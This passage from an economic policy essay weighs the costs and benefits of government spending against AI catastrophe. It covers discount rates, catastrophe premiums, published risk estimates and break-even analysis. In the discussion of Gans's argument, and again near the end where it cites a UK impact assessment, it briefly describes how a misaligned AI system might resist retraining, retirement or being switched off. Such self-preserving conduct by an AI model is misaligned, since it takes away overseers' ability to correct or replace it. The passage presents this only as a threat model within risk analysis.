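British regulators have moved away from a mathematical premium. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, assumed in its advice on chemical sites that the tolerable probability falls in direct proportion to the death toll. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, said that research had cast doubt on explicit weights for large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. A proportional limit is far less strict than the Dutch one, but it would still be unworkable for AI. If it started from the same point as the Dutch guideline,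 it would limit the probability of a billion deaths to one in a trillion a year.

HSE still left room for judgement. British firms must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says this decision should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefits before becoming grossly disproportionate. Applied to AI, a factor of ten would lower the cut in risk needed to justify the $10 billion programme from 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 650,000. This premium is generous, but unlike the Dutch square it does not grow without limit.

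### Why the values of preventing catastrophes do not add up

A government that faces several catastrophes cannot value each one separately and add the results. Martin and Pindyck (2015) illustrate this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two disasters that will each halve society's consumption at a future date. Consumption, c, is 1 today and will fall to 1/4 if both strike. Well-being in each period is −1/c, which has the same curvature as Jones's utility function. Without protection, total well-being is −1 − 4 = −5.

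If society gives up a share *w* of its consumption in both periods to prevent one disaster, future consumption is half of what remains, and well-being is −3 ÷ (1 − w). This equals −5 when *w* is 40%, so society would give up as much as 40% to prevent either disaster alone. If it prevents both, well-being is −2 ÷ (1 − w), which equals −5 when *w* is 60%. Society would therefore give up at most 60% of consumption to prevent both, less than the 80% total of the separate values.

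Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. But well-being is −4.62 if society prevents one disaster and −4.73 if it prevents both, so it should prevent only one. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so paying for the second lowers their well-being more.

Protection against one disaster is worth more while another still threatens, as with asteroid defence and climate change. If only one disaster threatened, society would pay 33% to prevent it. The threat of a second raises this to 40%, because people expect to be poorer.

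Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real hazards: epidemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With the curve used above, the values of preventing each one alone add up to 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven is worth only 34%. The best policy prevents five and leaves out climate change and earthquakes. With a sharper curve, the best policy includes climate change but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They call their inputs rough and do not include AI, but their results show that a project whose benefits exceed its costs may still not belong in the best set.

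Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.2% of GDP a year, which is too little for this problem to matter much. The problem would become serious if a government considered spending several per cent of national income on AI safety and similar sums on pandemics and climate change.

### Combining lost lives and lost income

In the example with two disasters, people lose only consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, add events that kill people but leave the survivors' incomes unchanged. They take the VSL to be seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With the same −1/c curve, a death is then as bad as permanently cutting that person's consumption by 87.5%. An event that kills a share *d* of the population is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by

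1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 7d)

In the model, an event that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. The equivalent fall is 78% if the event kills half of them and 87.5% if it kills everyone. It grows more slowly than the number of deaths because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The loss of well-being itself stays proportional to the number of deaths, so the model contains no catastrophe premium.

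The threat of one kind of disaster still affects the value of preventing the other. In a cautious version of the model, a pandemic strikes once in 50 years on average and typically kills about 4% of people. Society would permanently give up about 10% of its consumption to remove that threat, and about 23% to remove the threat of economic disasters. About 40% of the value of preventing pandemics exists only because society also faces economic disasters. Removing both threats is worth less than 31% of consumption, which is again less than the sum of the two separate values.

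### What a premium could pay for

A catastrophe could ruin the lives of survivors. Hospitals and power grids might stop working, and farms might lose the fuel and fertiliser they need. An analyst can count these losses directly. In Martin and Pindyck's model, permanently losing half of one's consumption is a seventh as bad as dying. If AI killed half of humanity and halved the survivors' consumption, the total loss would be about 14% greater than the loss from the deaths alone. If the survivors lost three-quarters of their consumption, it would be about 43% greater. Famine could kill many more people, but those deaths belong in the death toll. Both increases are far smaller than the one implied by the weight of 45 that an exponent of 1.2 gives.

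These losses do not grow steadily with the number of deaths either. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but barely reduced the survivors' consumption, according to Martin and Pindyck. A much larger death toll could cause the systems that survivors depend on to collapse, but extinction would leave no survivors to bear these losses.

Disasters that strike everyone at once are also hard to insure. Suppose that a million households each face a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, about 1,000 households claim each year, and an insurer can pay them by charging each household a little over $100 a year. If all the losses come together, the insurer has no claims in most years but owes $100 billion when the disaster happens, which is about a thousand years of premiums. Rheinberger and Treich add that an extreme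 event could destroy the courts and other institutions meant to compensate victims.

This is a good reason for governments to act before a disaster, especially when a firm could cause more damage than it could pay for. It is a weaker reason to raise the value assigned to each life, because insurance can support a victim's family but cannot compensate the victim. Uninsured losses to survivors belong in the analysis as separate costs.

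The end of humanity might also be a loss beyond the individual deaths, because it would end every language, science and family line and leave nobody to start again. In one calculation that Rheinberger and Treich describe, Posner valued each of 12 billion lives at $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction, for a total of $336 quadrillion. The $28 million is four times the value per life he used for a plague in the United States, which was $7 million. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.06 would also roughly quadruple the total for 12 billion deaths, so an exponent that looks small can still be excessive.

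An exponent also misrepresents the loss of humanity. It increases the weight of every death gradually, while humanity is lost only when too few people survive to recover. A disaster that killed five billion people would meet Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe but might leave three billion to rebuild. Adding a separate sum for extinction would be more accurate. Citizens' willingness to pay for future generations already covers part of that sum, so an analyst who counts that willingness to pay should add only the rest.

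### Whether extinction is worse than its deaths

The case for such a sum depends on extinction being worse than the deaths it involves. Some people deny that it is, because they think a loss must be a loss to somebody. Everyone who dies loses their remaining years, which the VSL already counts, and people who are never born lose nothing. On this view, extinction is exactly as bad as eight billion separate deaths, and the exponent should be one.

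Extinction could even be less bad than the same number of separate deaths, because nobody would be left to grieve. Schelling's family took one plane for this reason. This is a reason not to add a cost for grief to the standard estimate, but it does not justify reducing the estimate, because the VSL mostly leaves out other people's grief and the calculation has not added it.

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) discusses Jones's work and suggests that the public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, which would fit the low spending on asteroid defence. She also notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad at all, and cites Torbjörn Tännsjö. But people may instead spend little on preventing extinction because they misjudge small probabilities or expect other countries to pay.

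If each of these deaths counted for half as much as an ordinary death, the $10 billion AI programme would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 32,000 to break even.

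## Discount rates for a catastrophe expected within decades

Government spending on AI safety this year may prevent deaths five, ten or fifty years from now, so the analyst has to choose a discount rate, which determines how much a later benefit is worth today. Economists have argued about the rate for decades, mostly because of climate change. Shulman and Thornley avoided the argument by using 7%, the highest rate in federal guidance, and their package still passed the cost-benefit test.

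### Why later benefits count for less

One reason for discounting future benefits is impatience. Most people would rather have $100 now than $100 in ten years, even if they expect to be no richer by then.

The other reason to discount future benefits is that the money could earn a return elsewhere. At 7% a year after inflation, $10 billion grows to $19.7 billion in ten years. A safety programme that costs $10 billion now and yields benefits of $15 billion in ten years does worse than that investment.

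Agencies discount future lives as well as money. One argument for this is that if preventing a death costs $10 million both now and in ten years, a government that invests the $10 million at 7% can prevent almost two deaths later instead of one now. This argument is weaker for an AI catastrophe, because savings can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

The analyst discounts the VSL from the year of the deaths to the present. The VSL already covers the years the victims would have lived afterward, so discounting those years separately would count the delay twice.

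### The Ramsey formula

Many economists build the rate from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the discount rate for consumption. The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which society marks down future well-being only because it comes later. The variable *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a 1% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar about 1% less valuable.

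Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, gives the British government's figures as an example:

1.5% + 1.0 × 2.0% = 3.5%

Some philosophers, and Ramsey himself, held that it is wrong to give future people's well-being less weight, which makes δ zero. Even with δ at zero, the discount rate is 2.8% if η is 1.4, the value OMB used in 2023, and growth is the same 2%.

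In a simple economy, people save until the return on investment equals *r*, so the discount rate derived from impatience and growth matches the return on capital. In practice, taxes, risk and market power keep the return on private capital well above the rate savers earn on safe bonds. American guidance has dealt with this gap in different ways.

### The American rates since 2003

OMB set a default discount rate of 10% in its first guidelines for regulatory analysis and lowered it to 7% in 1992. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB asks agencies for two calculations, one at 3% and one at 7%. The 3% rate approximates the return on long-term government bonds and suits rules that mainly affect consumption. The 7% rate, which suits rules that mainly displace investment, approximates the pre-tax return on private capital. Agencies may add a calculation at a lower positive rate for rules with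 important effects on later generations.

In 2023 OMB replaced both rates with a single rate of 2%. It took the average real yield on ten-year Treasury securities from 1993 to 2022, which was 1.7%, and added 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation. For rules that displace investment, OMB told agencies to keep that rate and multiply the affected costs and benefits by a factor between 1.0 and 1.2. An AI programme that cost $10 billion and displaced only investment would count as costing at most $12 billion. Discounting at 7% instead of 2% has a much larger effect, reducing the present value of a benefit ten years away by 38%.

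OMB (2023) also published a schedule of declining rates, which stays at 2.0% until 2079 and then falls in steps to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. The rates fall because future interest rates are uncertain. If the right rate were equally likely to be 1% or 5% forever, a dollar due in 100 years would be worth 37 cents today at 1% and less than one cent at 5%, or 19 cents on average. A constant rate of 1.7% gives the same value, although the average of the two rates is 3%. For a dollar due in ten years, the equivalent constant rate is 2.8%. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths of interest rates to produce its schedule. The rates decline so slowly that a dollar due in 100 years is worth about 15 cents, compared with 14 cents at a constant 2%.

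The draft circular had proposed 1.7%, and most of the nine outside experts who reviewed it thought this too low or too precise. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist 2025) collects their comments. Christina Romer pointed out that years of expansionary monetary policy had held Treasury yields down, and suggested 2% to 3%. Joseph Cordes wanted 3%, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives. Kenneth Gillingham preferred 2% and advised against going back to 3% and 7%. Blomquist, himself a reviewer, proposed at least double the draft rate because many people face much higher interest rates than the Treasury does. Several reviewers also objected to using one rate without testing others.

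Blomquist sees a near consensus on about 3%. That reading is generous, since only four of the nine name 3% or more as their main rate in the passages he quotes. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental advocacy group EDGI, that experts widely back 2%. None of the quoted passages recommends 7%.

Part of the dispute is about values rather than evidence. Kenkel, a Cornell economist, argued that OMB's departures from standard practice, including those on discounting, reflected value judgements rather than new economics, and noted that the Ramsey model dates from 1928. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the choice of rate normative in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*. The older rates involve value judgements too,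 because choosing 7% means deciding how much weight to give future people.

The 2% rate had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 and to other final rules only since January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) brought back the 2003 circular and its 3% and 7% rates. The order also ended the declining schedule in an appendix to the 2023 circular.

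The 2003 rates were still in force in 2026. In a March memo, OMB (2026) set new discount rates under Circular A-94, but they apply only to lease-or-buy decisions and cost-effectiveness analyses. An agency could use them to find the cheapest way to reach a fixed AI safety goal, but not to decide whether the goal is worth its cost.

OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* confirms that A-4 requires discount rates of both 3% and 7%. OIRA uses only 7% for its tally of regulatory costs under the ten-for-one order. It acknowledges that the rate matters more in the analysis of a single rule, where benefits never come much before costs. An AI safety rule fits that description, since developers would pay for tests years before the catastrophe the tests might prevent.

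### How much the rate matters

The table shows what a dollar of future benefit is worth today.

| Years until the benefit | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% | Value at 2% divided by value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.91 | $0.86 | $0.71 | 1.3 |
| 10 | $0.82 | $0.74 | $0.51 | 1.6 |
| 20 | $0.67 | $0.55 | $0.26 | 2.6 |
| 100 | $0.14 | $0.05 | $0.001 | 120 |

The last row shows why climate economists disagree about the discount rate. Suppose a limit on emissions costs $1 billion now and prevents $20 billion of damage in 100 years. The benefit is worth $2.8 billion today at a 2% rate, $1.04 billion at 3%, and $23 million at 7%.

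If an AI catastrophe is expected in ten years, the present value of preventing it is 1.6 times as high at a 2% discount rate as at 7%. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the $10 billion AI programme has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 at 7%, or 1 in 104,000 at 2%, to justify its cost. Hardly anyone can estimate the programme's effect precisely enough for that difference to change their mind about whether to fund it.

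Even the factor of 1.6 depends on the government paying everything at the start and the whole benefit coming at the end. If the government pays for the $400 billion package in ten equal yearly instalments, and the risk falls by an equal amount in each of those years, discounting reduces costs and benefits in the same proportion, so the benefit-cost ratio is about 3.2 at any discount rate.

The rate becomes important again if the catastrophe is further away. Suppose the government pays for the package now and it still cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but the catastrophe would come more than ten years from now. The package passes only if the catastrophe is at most 17 years away at a 7% rate, 39 years at 3%, or 58 years at 2%. For a catastrophe a century away, the AI programme would need to cut the probability by about 1 in 17,500 at 2%, but by 1 in 146 at 7%.

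Some research might lower the risk for a long time. If a new safety method removes the same small amount of risk every year for the next century, its value at a 7% discount rate is about a third of its value at 2%. About half of the value at 7% comes from the first ten years.

The discount rate can matter more than the decision to give later generations standing. At a constant 2% rate, a benefit of $1 billion every year forever is worth $50 billion today, and everything after the first two centuries contributes only 2% of that. At 7%, the same stream is worth about $14 billion. An analyst who counts everyone born over the next million years but discounts at an ordinary rate therefore gives almost no weight to most of them. The enormous totals in longtermist arguments depend on a rate at or very near zero.

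### Rising incomes

Agencies raise the VSL as people get richer, and this offsets part of the discount rate. If a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by ε%, the value today of preventing a death falls with each year of delay by roughly

r − εg = δ + (η − ε)g

HHS's ε of 1 and its forecast of 1.1% growth reduce a 3% discount rate to an effective rate of about 1.9%, and a 7% rate to 5.8%. With the British figures, the growth terms cancel, leaving only the 1.5% for pure time preference.

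The growth term also cancels almost exactly in Jones's utility function, where η is 2 and the VSL rises by about 2% for each 1% rise in income. Richer people need an extra dollar less, but they have at least as much reason to stay alive. Growth is therefore a good reason to discount future money but not future lives.

This matters more if AI itself speeds up growth. Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year for a decade. With the British values for δ and η, the discount rate rises to 11.5%, and a dollar due in ten years is worth 34 cents. But the VSL also grows by a factor of 2.6, so a life saved in ten years is worth 87% of a life saved now. With an η of 1.4 and no impatience, the discount rate is 14% and a life saved in ten years is worth 70% of one saved now. Both percentages are higher than the 51% from a 7% rate and a fixed VSL. An analyst who raised the discount rate for fast growth but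 not the VSL would undervalue lives saved in ten years by a factor of 2.6.

The official rates would respond slowly to such growth. Under the 2023 formula, a single year with a real yield ten percentage points above normal would have raised the 30-year average by a third of a percentage point. The 3% and 7% rates in the 2003 circular are fixed.

A further adjustment to the discount rate depends on whether a policy helps most in good times or bad. The reviewer William Pizer reached his 3% by adding a risk premium of one percentage point to a safe rate of 2%. A premium makes sense for a project like a toll road, which earns most when the economy is doing well. OMB warned in 2023 that a higher rate would be wrong for measures that help most when other things go badly, and gave pandemic preparedness as a possible example.

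AI safety looks like insurance of the same kind, which would support a rate below 2%. However, an AI catastrophe is probably most likely in a world with very capable AI, and that world might also be unusually rich. A single average growth rate doesn't account for this connection. It is better to value the policy separately in a fast-growth and a slow-growth future, each with its own VSL and discount rate, and average the results, weighted by probability.

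### The chance of dying from something else

Preventing a death is worth less if the same person would soon have died anyway. If other hazards have a yearly probability *h* of killing everyone, the discount factor for a benefit *t* years away becomes

[(1 − h) ÷ (1 + r)]^t

This is nearly the same as adding *h* to the discount rate, so a 3% rate and a 1% yearly risk have about the same effect as a 4% rate.

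Some official discount rates already include a risk of catastrophe. British guidance has traditionally attributed one percentage point of its 1.5% to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out a policy's benefits. A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century, far more than most estimates of extinction risk, though the British definition also covers lesser upheavals that make a policy worthless. An analyst who uses such a rate should not add the same risk again. The rate should also exclude the part of AI risk that the policy removes, because otherwise the analyst would discount the policy's benefits for a danger that the policy prevents.

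An analysis that covers whoever is alive when the catastrophe would strike needs no extra discount for deaths from illness and accidents, since births and immigration replace the people who die. An analysis of only people alive today has to allow for those who will die before then.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that ignoring background risk has greatly inflated estimates of the value of preventing extinction. If the total risk of extinction is *R* per century and never changes, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − R) ÷ R full centuries. That is 99 centuries if the risk is 1%, but only four if the risk is 20%, a figure close to several well-known estimates of the risk this century. Permanently removing one danger is also worth less when others remain.

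Thorstad applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biosecurity programme. They counted ten billion people living for a million years. Under one of their estimates of biological risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total risk of 20% per century raises the cost to $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only this century, which Thorstad thinks more realistic, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

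So the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should value removing a single danger, unless they expect the other dangers to pass. Some longtermists believe that humanity is in a brief period of high risk, after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. If they are right, removing a single danger regains most of its lost value. Thorstad largely sets this possibility aside in the paper.

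His argument is strongest against analysts who count all future people and do not discount for time. A risk of 20% per century is only 0.22% a year, so adding it to a discount rate of 2% or 3% hardly changes the result. With a discount rate of zero, that risk is the only thing that keeps the total from growing for as long as humanity could last. Thorstad discusses a model by Christian Tarsney in which the yearly risk of extinction works exactly like a discount rate. The model compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it to gain 10,000 years of healthy life today. Preventing extinction comes out ahead only if the later risk is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century.

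Background risk usually has a small effect for people now alive. If other dangers had a 20% chance of killing everyone each century, the average American's remaining life expectancy of 44 years would fall by around 5%. If the chance were 20% each decade, it would fall by about 36%.

Background risk matters most to living people when a policy stops one route to catastrophe but leaves a similar one open. Suppose a rule keeps one company's system from killing everyone in 2030, but a rival's system kills everyone in 2032. Each person gains two years of life, worth $1.2 million at HHS's value of about $611,000 per year. An analyst who used HHS's VSL would instead record $14.1 million per person.

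## Estimating the risk and how far spending reduces it

A government that considers paying for AI safety needs to know how likely a catastrophe is without new action, and how much of that risk the money would remove. The benefit formula uses only the product of the two:

fall in probability = probability without the policy × share of that risk the policy removes

A government therefore cannot decide how much to spend from the probability of catastrophe alone. If one official thinks a catastrophe within the decade is 99.99% likely, and that a research programme would cut that risk by one part in 100,000, she expects the programme to lower the probability by about 0.001 percentage points. A colleague who puts the risk at 0.1%, but thinks the programme would cut it by a tenth, expects a fall of 0.01 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the programme is worth $6.5 billion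 by the first estimate and $65 billion by the second. As Parson pointed out in response to Posner, a risk that nobody can reduce does not justify any spending.

### Current estimates of the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) in May and June 2026. Respondents forecast the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one forecast for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. An agency needs a single number, so it has to estimate how likely rapid progress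 is. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the risk by 2050 is about 3%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers for a much milder event. In late 2025 the researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds (the Delphi method). The experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

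The risk estimates that reached the public in September 2026 came from individuals. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this alongside earlier estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds an estimate of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.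 Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
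| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Not stated | 10% to 20% |

Older surveys mainly show that estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question before it began. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through it together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential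 catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

Cost-benefit analysis uses expected values, so the gap between the median and the mean matters. If every respondent is equally likely to be right, the better input is the mean, which is three times the median. But a minority of very high answers can raise the mean, and nobody has a track record on this question that would show whether those answers should count so heavily.

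*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the 2023 question from 241 AI models by 33 developers. The models learn from human writing, so their agreement probably reflects what people have published and adds little evidence about the danger.

An analyst can't put any of these figures directly into the formula. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, and the VSL cannot price it. A catastrophe that kills 10% of Americans causes less than a fifth as many American deaths as the one in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation. To justify spending $10 billion, a programme would have to reduce the probability of this smaller catastrophe by about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 65,000 for theirs. Forecasts may also already account for future policy. Some of the institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to trigger protective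 laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their estimates are lower than the risk would be if the government never acted.

### Gans's reasons for expecting little danger

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that a superintelligent system would see people as a threat to its existence and kill everyone first. He observes that people are not slowing AI down, because it is worth too much to them. While that remains true, they have no reason to threaten the system, so it has no need to defend itself. This danger would arise only if AI stopped being economically valuable. Gans worries more about what malicious people could do with AI well before any system can judge whether humanity is useful.

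The technology journalist Carl Franzen reached a similar view during the September alarm. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), he argues that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful systems on their side in a fight. Intelligence is a weak guarantee that an AI would value humanity, since a misaligned system can also be very capable.

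Gans's argument is better, but an economy's dependence on AI protects AI in general more than any one system. Developers retire valuable models when better ones arrive, and they retrain models that misbehave. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist both, even in an economy that depends on AI. The argument also leaves out harm that a system causes as a side effect of pursuing something else. It is a reason to lower the estimated probability of one route to catastrophe. If that halves the total risk, and a programme still removes the same share, the programme is worth half as much. The argument is also a reason to prioritise preventing misuse, for example by screening orders for dangerous DNA, over research on the goals of AI systems.

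### What agencies do without a probability

Agencies often have to regulate hazards whose probability nobody has measured. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells them to report a range of results and show which assumptions change the answer. For rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, it calls for a formal analysis of probabilities and suggests expert judgement, including Delphi panels, as one source for them. If there is too little scientific evidence even for that analysis, an agency may present several scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

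If an important benefit remains unquantified, OMB recommends calculating how large it must be for the policy's total benefits to equal its costs (break-even analysis), then judging whether the actual benefit is likely to be at least that large.

The Department of Homeland Security relies on this method because it cannot predict how often terrorists will attack. In 2016 the Coast Guard, which belongs to the department, required high-risk port facilities to check workers' identity cards with electronic readers. It put the cost at about $22 million a year and used a break-even analysis for the benefit. Take a round figure of $5 billion for the deaths and damage from one successful attack on a port:

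$5 billion ÷ $22 million a year = about 227 years

The rule pays for itself if it prevents one such attack every 227 years. Only attacks that the readers would stop count, so if they would foil one attempt in ten, terrorists would have to try about once every 23 years for the rule to break even.

The same correction was more damaging to the case for another of the department's measures, airport body scanners. Mark Stewart and John Mueller, who study the costs of counterterrorism, estimated in 2011 that the scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year and lower the risk of a bomb on an airliner by 5% to 10%. They put the loss from a successful attack at $2 billion to $50 billion. At the midpoints of those ranges, the scanners save about $2 billion per attempted attack, so they break even at roughly 0.6 attempts a year, and a real threat can produce far fewer attempts than that.

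The table applies the method to AI programmes of three sizes, using Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs. The last three columns show the share of the risk that a programme has to remove under three estimates of the risk over the next decade: at least 10% (Hubinger), about 1% (Ord) and roughly 0.016% (converted from the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100).

| Cost | Fall in probability needed | Share of a 10% risk | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.016% risk |
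|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 10 |

The sceptics could reasonably reject the $10 billion programme, because few research budgets reduce the problem they target by a tenth. They would find it harder to reject the $100 million programme.

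The small thresholds also make break-even analysis less useful. The method helps when officials can tell whether a rule is likely to meet the threshold, but nobody can distinguish a programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 6.5 million from one that does nothing. If officials only had to find the threshold plausible, almost any proposal labelled "AI safety" would pass. An agency should therefore also ask how the spending would lower the risk, and assign a probability to each step.

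Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, without waiting for an estimate of its probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle may settle whether a government should act, but it doesn't help a finance ministry choose between spending $100 million and $10 billion. Even a rough estimate of how far spending reduces the risk would be more useful for that choice.

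### Pricing AI disasters as terrorism insurers do

Insurers normally price a risk from past losses, but there are none for severe AI disasters. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Terrorism looked just as uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) that the US government take the same approach to AI that it took to terrorism then.

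Under a 2002 law, the Treasury shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. Since 2016 it has run a yearly "data call", in which officials write one detailed scenario and insurers calculate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the market must take part, and at least 90% respond. Estimated losses from one past scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

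Insurers in the data call estimate the loss if the scenario happens. They do not estimate how likely it is. An earlier theoretical paper, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues' *Dark Speculation* (2025), goes further and has underwriters supply probabilities too. In its simplest model,

expected yearly loss = expected events per year × average loss per event

If an AI-assisted attack on the banking system would happen once every 50 years on average and cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who relies only on past events would record that loss as zero, because no such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team invent such scenarios and a separate team of underwriters price them, so that nobody judges their own scenario. They expect this to raise some fears and calm others, since a scenario that makes little sense in detail will get a low probability.

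The proposal would help most with mid-sized disasters, such as a failure of the power grid, where the loss is hard to add up. For extinction, the VSL already gives the loss, but the analysis still needs estimates of the probability and the effect of spending. Underwriters have no special knowledge of either, and they would have no money at stake on events that nobody insures. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and set off others, but they answer that only a trial can show whether the method scales. A trial would cost $7 million and would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by 1 in 92 million or prevented one ordinary accident. The detailed stories may be more useful than the loss estimates, because officials who follow a disaster step by step can see where they could have stopped it.

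### What official assessments of AI rules have counted

No official assessment of an AI rule in the United States, the European Union or Britain appears to have put a money value on deaths from an AI catastrophe. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) came closest to raising the subject, listing existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the costs that developers impose on others. It describes how a system might use a destructive method to reach a harmless goal or resist being switched off, and calls it "prudent and sensible" to prepare.

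The totals included none of this. The department put a monetary value on only one benefit, extra demand for AI products, on the theory that regulation makes the public trust them more. It listed reduced harm to consumers as a benefit but did not quantify it. Its preferred option, under which existing regulators would have a duty to consider a set of AI principles, had estimated benefits of £35.9 million over ten years and costs of £387.0 million, a net cost of £351.1 million. A central AI regulator with mandatory requirements had estimated benefits of £56.7 million and costs of £7.6 billion.

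A break-even analysis would have been easy to add. If preventing a death is worth about £2 million, the preferred option needed to save about 175 statistical lives over the decade to cover the gap. Ignoring discounting, that is equivalent to reducing the probability of an event that kills everyone in Britain by about 1 in 380,000. The central regulator would have needed a reduction of about 1 in 18,000. Ministers could then have asked whether telling regulators to consider some principles would have any effect on a superintelligent system, a much better question than whether it would increase software sales.

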